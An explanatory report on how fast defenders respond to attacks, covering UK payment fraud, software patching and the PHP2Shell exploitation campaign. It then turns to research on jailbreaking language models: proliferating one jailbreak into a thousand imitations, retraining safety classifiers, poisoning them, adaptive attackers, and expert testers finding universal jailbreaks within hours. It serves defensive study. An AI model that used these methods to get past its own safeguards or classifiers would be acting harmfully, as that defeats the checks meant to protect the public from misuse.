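Banks have more time to respond to fraud in card payments than in transfers. A cardholder who disputes a fraudulent charge weeks later can often get the money back through the card system. If the bank blocks the card before the goods have left the shop, the shop can cancel the order, so the time before shipping serves as a hold without anyone having to impose one. A bank can therefore reasonably approve a card payment first and investigate it afterwards.

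With an instant transfer, the criminal can move the money on within minutes. A fraud label that arrives the next day may help the bank recognise later frauds, but it probably comes too late to recover the money, and any refund then has to come from someone other than the criminal.

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. In 2025 victims got back £354.3 million, or 61% of what they lost, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Computer Weekly quotes a regulator's figure of 88%, but for a total of only £173 million, which suggests it covers only payments within the mandatory scheme.

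Refunds cover the victim's loss and give banks a stronger reason to prevent fraud, but they don't reduce what the attacker earns. Neither does reversing a card payment once the attacker has the goods. In the earlier profit formula, only stopping a payment in time lowers the attacker's earnings.

### Fraud losses in 2025

The latest British figures are in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The report separates authorised push payment (APP) fraud from unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent. These categories roughly correspond to deceiving customers and attacking payment systems, although unauthorised fraud often begins with deception too, such as a phishing site. Open Banking (2026) reports that newer scams increasingly blur the distinction between the two types.

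The losses and the total number of cases below come from Payment Expert (2026), and the number of APP cases comes from Computer Weekly. The other figures are calculated from these.

| | Unauthorised fraud | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in 2025 | £703.4 million | £576.4 million |
| Change in losses from 2024 | −5% | +19% |
| Cases | about 3.8 million | over 280,000 |
| Average loss per case | about £190 | about £2,000 |

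Unauthorised losses fell even though the number of cases rose. An article published by UK Finance attributes this to investment in detection and prevention. The pattern could have arisen because banks became quicker to block stolen cards, so criminals got fewer payments out of each one, or because criminals chose smaller payments to avoid attention.

Authorised push payment (APP) fraud gives a bank much less to detect. The customer logs in from their own device with the right password, and the only unusual thing may be the payment. City AM reports that about two-thirds of cases started online. The bank can't see the online conversations that led to those payments, so a faster fraud classifier can't do much about a scam that runs for weeks on a social network before any money moves.

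APP losses might have risen further without the payment delays, so the rise doesn't show that the delays failed, even though 2025 was their first full year. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in transfers within the same bank and abroad, which the mandatory reimbursement scheme doesn't cover. Criminals may have moved to these payments because banks had less reason to stop them. Some may also have switched from using stolen cards to deceiving customers, in which case better card security would have contributed to the rise in APP fraud.

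Even the headline figures are easy to misread. UK Finance reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of fraud, or 70p in every £1 attempted. That share matches the other figures only if APP losses are excluded, and including them lowers it to 57p. Case counts are also hard to compare across years. TechRound, citing the previous year's edition, reported 3.31 million cases for 2024, which would make the 4.06 million in 2025 a rise of 23%. UK Finance puts the rise at 11%, which implies that it has since revised the 2024 figure to about 3.66 million.

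Annual fraud losses depend on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the amount taken each time, and a change in speed can affect all three. Isolating the effect of speed would require banks to publish how long each fraud ran before they stopped it and how much money left the account in that time.

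## Software patches and downloadable models: fixes that others must install

A bank can change its fraud checks on its own computers and protect every customer at once. A company whose software runs on other people's machines can only publish a fix and wait for them to install it. Attackers can also learn from the fix where the flaw was. Developers of downloadable AI models have even less control, because some of the people holding a copy don't want it fixed.

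### How a patch helps attackers

A patch replaces faulty code with corrected code. An attacker can compare the two versions to find the flaw and write an exploit, a working attack that uses it. The attacker must then use the exploit before people install the patch. In the four-phase cycle, the patch starts Defense on the machines that have it but may start Attack on those that don't.

Suppose the number of unpatched machines halves every H days and the exploit is ready x days after the patch. Then the share of machines still unpatched when attacks start is 2^(−x/H). The figures below are invented.

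| Time for half the machines to get the patch | Still open if the exploit takes 14 days | Still open if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% | 98% |
| 7 days | 25% | 91% |
| 2 days | 0.8% | 71% |

A faster exploit hurts prompt defenders most. It does little extra harm to the slowest group, because most of that group's machines would have been exposed anyway. A defender who halves the number of unpatched machines every two days protects almost all of them from an exploit that arrives two weeks after the patch, but fewer than a third from one that arrives after a day. To keep the unpatched share below 10% in the one-day case, the defender would need to patch half the machines within about 7 hours and keep up that rate.

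AI may well speed up writing exploits more than installing patches. An exploit writer gets the clear signal of success that Chismon described, while the owner of a live system has to find every affected machine and often wait for a quiet hour to restart it. Landolt and colleagues had good reason to assume that a better model doesn't make users install patches sooner.

### Two measures of the time to exploit

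The most alarming figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard created by Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig. It measures the time from a flaw's publication in the US government's vulnerability database to the earliest exploit in any of six sources. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gives a median of 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 and 84 days for those disclosed in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* reports that the median later fell to about one day. StackHawk, which sells security testing, quotes a 2026 figure of −23 hours, which would put the typical exploit almost a day before disclosure. The Clock's published method sets negative times to zero before taking the median, so the −23 hours must come from a different calculation.

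The security company VulnCheck finds that attackers take much longer. In its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before publication day fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. That share was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the 2025 rise has so far been temporary.

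The Clock draws partly on VulnCheck's data, so the gap must come largely from what each counts as exploitation. The Clock counts the first exploit of any kind, and its sources include a collection of published exploit code. VulnCheck counts a flaw only once there is evidence that attackers have used it. A researcher's demonstration can appear months before a real attack.

The Clock also groups flaws by when they were disclosed, while VulnCheck groups them by when someone first saw them exploited. A flaw disclosed this spring and first exploited in 2029 can't be in the Clock's figures yet, so the Clock's recent medians are too low. StackHawk concedes this, but argues that the bias can only pull the figure towards zero, not below it.

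That is true of a single flaw but not of a median. Suppose that, of every 100 flaws that attackers will ever exploit, they exploit 30 before disclosure and the other 70 at an even rate over the following 1,000 days. The true median time from disclosure to exploitation is about 286 days. But 100 days after disclosure, attackers have exploited only 7 of those 70, so 30 of the 37 flaws counted so far have negative times and the median is below zero, although attackers are no faster than before.

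VulnCheck's method avoids this problem but has others. Attacks can be recorded only once someone notices them, so the measured times from publication to attack are probably too long, and better reporting would shorten them even if attackers didn't speed up. The publication date is also an imperfect starting point. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that some flaws appear in public advisories and are attacked before they receive a catalogue entry. Attacks on or before publication day therefore include some on flaws that defenders already knew about.

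VulnCheck's data are the better guide to whether attackers are speeding up, and the median suggests that they are, though by far less than the Clock implies. Defenders still cannot count on having 80 days, because about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. That is about 40% of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counts as newly exploited. Those 495 equal only 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, so defenders have the difficult task of working out which few need a patch immediately.

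AI has not yet changed that proportion much. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that frontier models have so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The count only partly supports him. Researchers usually announce that they used AI and attackers don't, so the count mostly covers flaws that defenders found.

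### How long installation takes

Google's threat intelligence team measured the time to exploitation from the release of the patch, which is closer to x in the formula. In older figures quoted by StackHawk, attackers exploited 12% of already disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

Installing a patch often takes longer than that. The security company Qualys studied 52 flaws that attackers were using, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Half were attacked before public disclosure, so patching on the day of disclosure would have been too late to prevent the first attacks. When staff install fixes by hand, the average time can be four to five times the median, because some machines stay unpatched for so long. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular programming framework, the average was 266 days, which at that ratio would put the median at about two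 months. The average matters more here than the median because attackers can scan the internet for machines that are still unpatched.

Organisations are also taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already use, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security vendor's summary of a large annual study of data breaches.

### PHP2Shell: two years to a fix

In October 2026 this race involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without a password run code on a server.

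The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one vulnerability to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing something else. Nobody then knew how to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software, creating a new weakness or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree, and let the work stall repeatedly. The Foundation, a non-profit that funds PHP's development, calls this a "structural failure".

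AI-assisted research ended the uncertainty. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. Separate teams had reported the flaw within two weeks of each other, so attackers with similar tools could probably find it too, and keeping it secret was safe only for a short time.

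AI had greatly shortened the search for the flaw, but the fix still took 71 days from Calif's report to release. AI helped the PHP team check reports and group duplicates, but people made every decision and worked on every patch. They also had to go through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

### The leak and the emergency release

The Foundation planned a coordinated disclosure in which large hosting companies and software distributors would get the patch early, under an embargo, and install or package it before everyone else learned of the flaw. Such a disclosure gives defenders a head start, much like the early access to AI models that Landolt and colleagues recommend.

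It worked until two days before the planned release. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. According to *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware), one source of the leak was a forum user who didn't know about the restrictions. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that copies of the video kept circulating after Calif deleted it and sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit. The Foundation checked several of these attempts that evening and found none that worked. It brought the release forward by a day, but couldn't publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix.

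Early on 21 October the software supplier Chainguard published its own packages containing the fix, before the official release. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the patch while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploitation justified the decision. ericlbarnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't hold up. Lorenc's worry had some basis: InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October. But a single early attempt is a weak reason to make the patch available to attackers while most defenders had nothing to install.

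Customers of central services had the least to do when the official fix came out later that day. Stewart (2026) told the hosting service's customers in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that their sites were already safe and they didn't need to do anything. InfoQ reports that people who ran their own servers spent the day finding out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed.

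Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day rather than wait. Going offline stops the attack immediately without a patch, but it also blocks every legitimate visitor, which amounts to a false-positive rate of 100%. An owner can tolerate that for a few hours while testing a fix.

Many servers may never get a patch. The new releases covered only PHP 8.2 and later. VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them showed a version that no longer receives updates, though not all of these were necessarily vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might go without a patch. In the formula above, the open share eventually falls to zero, but on that estimate it would level off at around 50%.

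### What attackers achieved

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts rose sharply soon after the release. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

Confirmed break-ins followed within a week. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October. Another security company, Dream, described a more serious campaign and attributed it to a Chinese group. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them to 240 targets and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of these they only left themselves a way back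 in, and they concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

These attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux and adapted their exploit to one make of firewall. Jones (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Palo Alto Networks in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*. Firewall owners can't install PHP's fix until the manufacturer builds it into its own software. The attackers needed only two or three days after PHP released the fix.

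The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) also mentions a breach at a European government body, but that claim remains unsettled.

The feared mass attack did not come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the embargo, which largely held despite the leak, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. He had expected a wave of mass hacks and thinks defenders were lucky. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known victims can't settle that, because the emergency response may have kept it low. The need to adapt the exploit to each target probably also helped a great deal, since millions of attempts produced few known successes even though many servers remained unpatched. A flaw that attackers could exploit the same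 way everywhere would have been a much harder test of the patching system.

The first patch was also not enough. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a further flaw had reopened the same route. Heldt and colleagues saw the same pattern when AI defenders stopped an attack but not its variants. A second fix takes one more deployment for a central service, but for PHP it means asking millions of owners to install an update again.

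### Three days to patch

Governments have responded to faster attacks with shorter patching deadlines. A 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can give federal agencies as little as three days to fix a flaw. CISA warned of PHP2Shell exploitation on Monday 26 October, and agencies had until that Thursday to install the patches (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

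The usual objection is that organisations can't test and deploy a fix that quickly. Alspach notes that the ability to respond may depend heavily on an organisation's size. The PHP case also gives the objection some support, since many operators needed the whole first day just to find out what they were running, and PHP's developers had hesitated for months because they feared breaking other people's software.

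The deadline is easier to justify if it applies only to flaws that attackers are known to be using. There are few enough of these that an organisation can postpone other work to fix them, and it can restrict access to a server while it tests the patch. The more serious weakness is that the countdown starts late. CISA set its deadline after there was evidence of exploitation, and most of the firewall break-ins that Dream described happened before the three days began. A short deadline protects the machines that attackers haven't reached, which may be most of them in a slow campaign.

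### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its developer can publish a safer version, just as PHP's developers can publish a patch. Website owners have a reason to install the patch because they want to keep attackers out. But an attacker who downloaded the model to get help with a weapon has no reason to install the safer version, and can keep the old copy indefinitely.

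The Defense phase never begins for those copies. Once a way around the built-in safeguards works, the exposure share stays at 100% however fast the developer responds. The variant cost also stops protecting anyone, because one person can alter the model and share it with everyone else. A quick response protects only later releases. This still helps if the next model is much more capable, since people who want the extra capability have to deal with its newer safeguards.

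Defenders are better placed when the user wants the protection. A company that runs an email assistant on an open-weight model doesn't want hidden instructions in a message to take over the assistant, so it will probably install a version that resists prompt injection better. But it still faces the same testing and deployment delays as the owner of a PHP server.

An open-weight model's safeguards against misuse have to last from the day of release, and current ones are fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they are easier to remove than those on hosted models, and that people can use the models where nobody monitors them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a more durable method, which is to filter material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. Models trained this way resisted deliberate attempts to restore that knowledge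 for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a request, for instance through a search tool. Filtering makes misuse harder, but it can't adapt to methods invented after release.

Because the developer can't repair a mistake after release, it makes sense to test what the model could do with no safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's researchers did this in 2025 before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still did less well than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The test supports a decision to release without assuming that any safeguard will hold, but it can't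 rule out that better tools will later make the same model more dangerous.

A company that runs a model only on its own servers controls every copy, unless someone steals the parameters. It can change a safety classifier for all users at once, as Anthropic did after the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak in mid-2026.

Attackers can respond by switching models. In the firewall campaign, Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally relies on the company's servers. They had also used DeepSeek and Kimi, two families of downloadable Chinese models. Nobody can cut off a downloaded copy of DeepSeek the way Anthropic can cut off a customer. The benefit of a fast fix to a hosted model therefore depends on how much more an attacker could do with that model than with the best downloadable one.

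## An experiment in blocking jailbreaks from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how few examples of a new jailbreak a company needs to update a hosted model's safety classifier to block it. The models tested in November 2024 are now long out of date, but the method has since gone into use. Later researchers have also tried similar methods against attackers who respond to the defence.

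### Accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed

Fixed defences had a poor record, and people had publicly broken even some of the best within hours of release. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will work, watch for the first successes, and then quickly block the whole class of attack.

Blocking the whole class of jailbreaks is the difficult part. A filter that recognised only the exact prompt would be as easy to evade as a malware signature. If the update also stops close variants, the attacker has to find a different strategy, which takes more effort than rewording the prompt.

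### The test

The researchers chose six known families of jailbreak, each with its own strategy. For each family they prepared one set of attacks for the defence to learn from, a second set of the same type to test it on, and a third set of altered variants to imitate what an attacker might try after being blocked. Each set used 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set, so a defence couldn't do well by memorising topics.

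The researchers attacked three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to check each user prompt before the model answered. They did not check the answers because doing so can delay them. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

### From one jailbreak to a thousand

A classifier trained on a single example of a jailbreak might learn to block the topic rather than the technique. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues used a language model to write many imitations of the jailbreak, a method called "proliferation".

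They gave the language model the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a prompt that applied it to the new request. They repeated this 1,000 times per family, using many different harmful requests. The resulting imitations share a strategy but vary in topic, so the classifier can learn to recognise the strategy.

The full collection had about 6,000 attacks, or 5,000 for GPT-4o, because one family never worked on that model. The researchers trained the classifier on these attacks and an equal number of harmless requests from real users, then adjusted its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. The method worked even though many of the imitations were poor copies of the original.

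Malware analysts and fraud investigators spend much of their time labelling new cases. In this experiment, one confirmed jailbreak provides the label for a thousand training examples, so once someone has found that jailbreak, the defender mainly needs computing power.

### How well it worked

Retraining the classifier was one of five ways of using the imitations that Peng and colleagues compared.

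| Method | How it blocks attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the safety classifier further on the imitations | Best on both observed types and variants |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Cut success more than 15-fold on observed types, but did much worse on variants |
| Simple classifier | Compares numerical summaries of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on variants |
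| Examples for the classifier | Shows the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks | Kept more of its effect on variants than the previous two |
| Added reminder | Adds text to the user's prompt that reminds the model of its principles | Sometimes did better on variants than on observed types |

With one observed example per family, retraining cut the attack success rate (the fraction of attempts that get past the defence) by 99.6% on observed types and 93.6% on variants. Of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have worked before, about 4 of the observed types and 64 of the variants would still work.

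When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, repeated to match the size of the dataset with imitations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets. With 1,000 imitations per family, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Using the strongest available model instead of the weakest to write the imitations cut attack success by about 40%, though the improvement was uneven across the models in between.

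All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, which came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, Llama Guard 2, partly because the researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals from rising. They also note that it had probably not been trained on requests from this collection before, so some of its good result may come from training on them. The collection had been filtered for inappropriate content, so it is an easy test of false positives and little guide to how often the system would refuse a biology student whose legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones.

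Average success rates also understate the threat from someone who keeps trying. If a variant worked half the time before the update (an invented figure), a 93.6% cut leaves a success rate of 3.2%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts then has a 96% chance of at least one success. For an observed type, with its 99.6% cut, the chance is 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version will tend to block the next, so the true chances are probably lower. Each blocked attempt also gives the company another opportunity to notice the account.

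### An opponent who stands still

Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the updated classifier to design an attack around it. The 93.6% therefore measures how far an update generalises, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better than the variants. The researchers also updated the defence against all the jailbreak families at once. A company would patch jailbreaks one at a time, and each new patch could weaken earlier ones.

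The researchers warned that attackers who knew the method might exploit it. *Rapid Poison* has since shown that attackers can corrupt the classifier through the jailbreaks it learns from, making it block harmless requests or miss real attacks, even when only 1% of the training data is bad. A company that retrains automatically on what attackers send gives them some control over its next defence. Checking the imitations before training would reduce that risk but also slow the response.

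The experiment measured how many examples the defence needed, but not how long it would take to deploy. Training an 8-billion-parameter classifier for one pass over 10,000 to 12,000 prompts is a small job by current standards, so most of the delay in practice probably comes from finding the jailbreak, testing the new classifier and deciding to release it.

### Noticing the first success

The benchmark assumes that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, using checks that are too slow or expensive to run before the user sees the answer. This is plausible for crude attacks, but a convincingly disguised one can also get past the later checks.

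Piet, Chow and colleagues built one such check in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). When a model gives a harmful answer, their system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carried and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the jailbreak gets harmful answers across at least five kinds of harm, the system labels it universal, meaning that it works across a class of blocked requests. The system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

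When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that most alerts are false. If 100 of every million requests are successful jailbreaks (again an invented figure), the system finds 96 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. People would have to sort through the alerts before anyone could safely retrain on them. Piet and colleagues suggest using the system to alert analysts, and doubt that it suits automatic retraining.

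A different approach is to look for prompts unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, found that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of the same requests in three kinds of disguise. Their classifier flagged 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unusual and was then trained on them. It typically needed two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, while Llama Guard needed four. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted by making a jailbreak look ordinary could avoid both the block and the update.

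### When a quick fix is enough

Peng and colleagues set out the conditions under which their approach could prevent serious misuse. The company has to discover a jailbreak before malicious users do much with it. This is more likely if most of the people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users, and if the company pays them for reporting what they find. The company also needs procedures for testing and deploying a fix quickly.

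The third condition concerns the type of harm. The researchers say that relying only on rapid response may not be enough if one answer can cause great damage. Rapid response works better when harm builds up over many uses. It also helps if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous, because the company then gets a warning.

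Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company adopted the method when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company aimed to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, depending on how serious the threat was. To find jailbreaks, it used slower, more accurate monitors to check past conversations, paid outside testers for universal jailbreaks, and watched public forums and black markets.

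Besides quick fixes, Anthropic used classifiers on prompts and answers to make universal jailbreaks hard to find. How long such safeguards hold against experts is a separate question. Anthropic's case for using both depends on the harm condition. The safeguards were aimed at biological weapons, and after consulting experts the company concluded that a model could help mostly with long processes that require repeated interactions. It accepted that a user might extract a single, commonly available fact.

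That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how far apart the repeated interactions are. Someone who needs 50 answers and can ask for them all in one afternoon will finish before a fix that takes a week. The fix interrupts a project only if the person has to come back later with questions they couldn't have foreseen, for example after a failed experiment. Practical work of this kind probably raises such questions, so a fix within days could still help a lot. It would help much less against someone collecting written instructions.

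### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues also added calendar time, which the original experiment lacked. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They reconstructed part of this record by sampling about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from just 76 prompts on a public website, according to each prompt's popularity at the time.

A detector trained on the first month of data and never retrained caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. With weekly retraining, it caught 99.7%. It did equally well whether people labelled the new prompts or the detector used its own labels. These jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the detector's own labels stayed almost entirely correct, whereas self-labelling had made a malware detector perform worse than it did without retraining.

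The researchers then made the task harder by starting the detector with only one week of human labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector caught while wrongly flagging 0.3% of harmless requests.

| Labels used for retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The detector's own labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

Without retraining, the detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks. The retraining schedule hardly mattered when the detector learned from human labels. When it learned from its own labels, it gained from weekly retraining but almost nothing from slower schedules, probably because the jailbreaks changed enough between retrainings for it to mislabel some of them. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the smallest differences may be chance.

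These attackers weren't trying to get past the detector, and Piet and colleagues assumed that they didn't know about it. Attackers whose jailbreaks were blocked every week would have had a reason to change them faster. The detector also did badly on new strategies, catching only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two automated attack methods missing from its training data. An update can generalise well to variants of a known family of jailbreaks and still give little protection against a new one.

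### Attackers who adapt in turn

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) let both the attacking and defending models learn. The attacking model searched for jailbreaks against the defending model, the defending model trained on the successful ones, and the attacking model then searched again. The attacker's success rate was 73% in the first round and 7% after the second. After the first update, the most common kind of successful attack fell from about a quarter of the total to less than 5%, and the attacker switched to other kinds, much as Facebook's attackers moved to browser extensions.

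The final 7% applies only to the attacker the defender had trained against. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a new, continually evolving attacker against the defending models released by Wang and colleagues and by a similar project, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time. Two rounds of training against one attacker had evidently taught the defender to resist that attacker's methods, but not much about jailbreaks in general.

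In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) updated a defence without any retraining. After each successful attack, a language model writes a short rule about what went wrong, and the system shows the defended model the most relevant rules when later requests arrive. They tested it against two automated attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's responses. The table gives the attack success rates.

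| Defended model | Attacker | No defence | Best of four other defences | Defence updated after each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
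| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The updated defence did best in every comparison, but by very different margins. On DeepSeek V4 Flash it let through less than a quarter as many attacks as the best alternative, while on Kimi K3 it was at most a few points ahead. The defences also differed in other aspects of their design, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of updating.

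To measure the effect of continued updates, Le and colleagues ran a separate test in which they stopped adding rules after the first 100 harmful requests while X-Teaming kept attacking GLM 5.2. Over the whole run, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with continued updates. The rules from the first 100 requests therefore provided 10 of the 14 percentage points of improvement, and continued updating provided the other 4.

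Updating the defence also increased the effort needed for a successful attack. Out of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo broke the undefended DeepSeek model on 98, and these successes took a median of 3 rounds of revision. Against the updated defence, it succeeded on 10, with a median of 11.5 rounds. That is almost four times as many, though a program can make a dozen revisions with little effort.

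The updates made the model slightly less useful to honest users. On one set of harmless tasks, the model scored 66.9% without the rules, 64.7% with frozen rules and 63.1% when the defence kept learning during those tasks. Some of the tasks included steps that looked harmful on their own, so the defence wrote rules against those steps and then blocked similar harmless work.

### What a refusal gives away

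An attacker can learn from every refusal they read. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents, which sometimes need to know why a safeguard stopped an action so they can finish the task another way. For example, if the safeguard explains that a new payment address must appear in two documents, an honest agent will look for the second document, but an attacker will forge one.

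They developed their safeguard over four rounds of updates on each side. They kept every earlier version of the attacker and chose opponents that exposed the safeguard's current weaknesses. They did this because training only against the newest attacker can make a safeguard vulnerable to older attacks again, as happened with the naive Bayes spam filter.

Man and colleagues then froze the safeguard and tested it on new tasks, against an attacker who saw every message and adapted in response. Across three agents, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of cases, compared with 78.4% without a safeguard and 55.0% with the best alternative. Each case allowed only five attempts, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The safeguard still worked fairly well without further updates, because much of the iteration happened before the test, when the defender controlled both attack and defence.

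The wording of the refusals mattered too. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the safeguard gave no explanation and 39.3% when its explanations were based on hand-written rules. When the explanations were refined over the training rounds, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, and agents under attack completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks. The refined explanations therefore recovered much of the lost usefulness while barely helping the attacker.

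## How long model safeguards hold against expert testers

Most of the attackers in those experiments were programs or fixed sets of prompts, which are an easier test than skilled people. The UK government's AI Security Institute has spent more than two years attacking the safeguards of leading models, often before release. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks and record how long each one takes to find. If repairs make a safeguard stronger overall, that time should rise over successive rounds of attack and repair.

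### Several rounds of repair on one model

The newest published results show little sign of such a rise. In July 2026 OpenAI described several rounds of testing on its GPT-5.6 models, in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. The testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as searching software for flaws, and did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

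For the previous model, GPT-5.5, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request they had been given. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check the final version because the copy it received was misconfigured.

Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and neither gives the hours for each round on GPT-5.6, so later rounds may have taken longer than earlier ones. But no repair stopped the institute's testers from finding another way through. OpenAI's internal tests help explain why, since they show a repair working against one particular jailbreak. Using the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards, and further changes cut that to zero.

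### From ten minutes to seven hours

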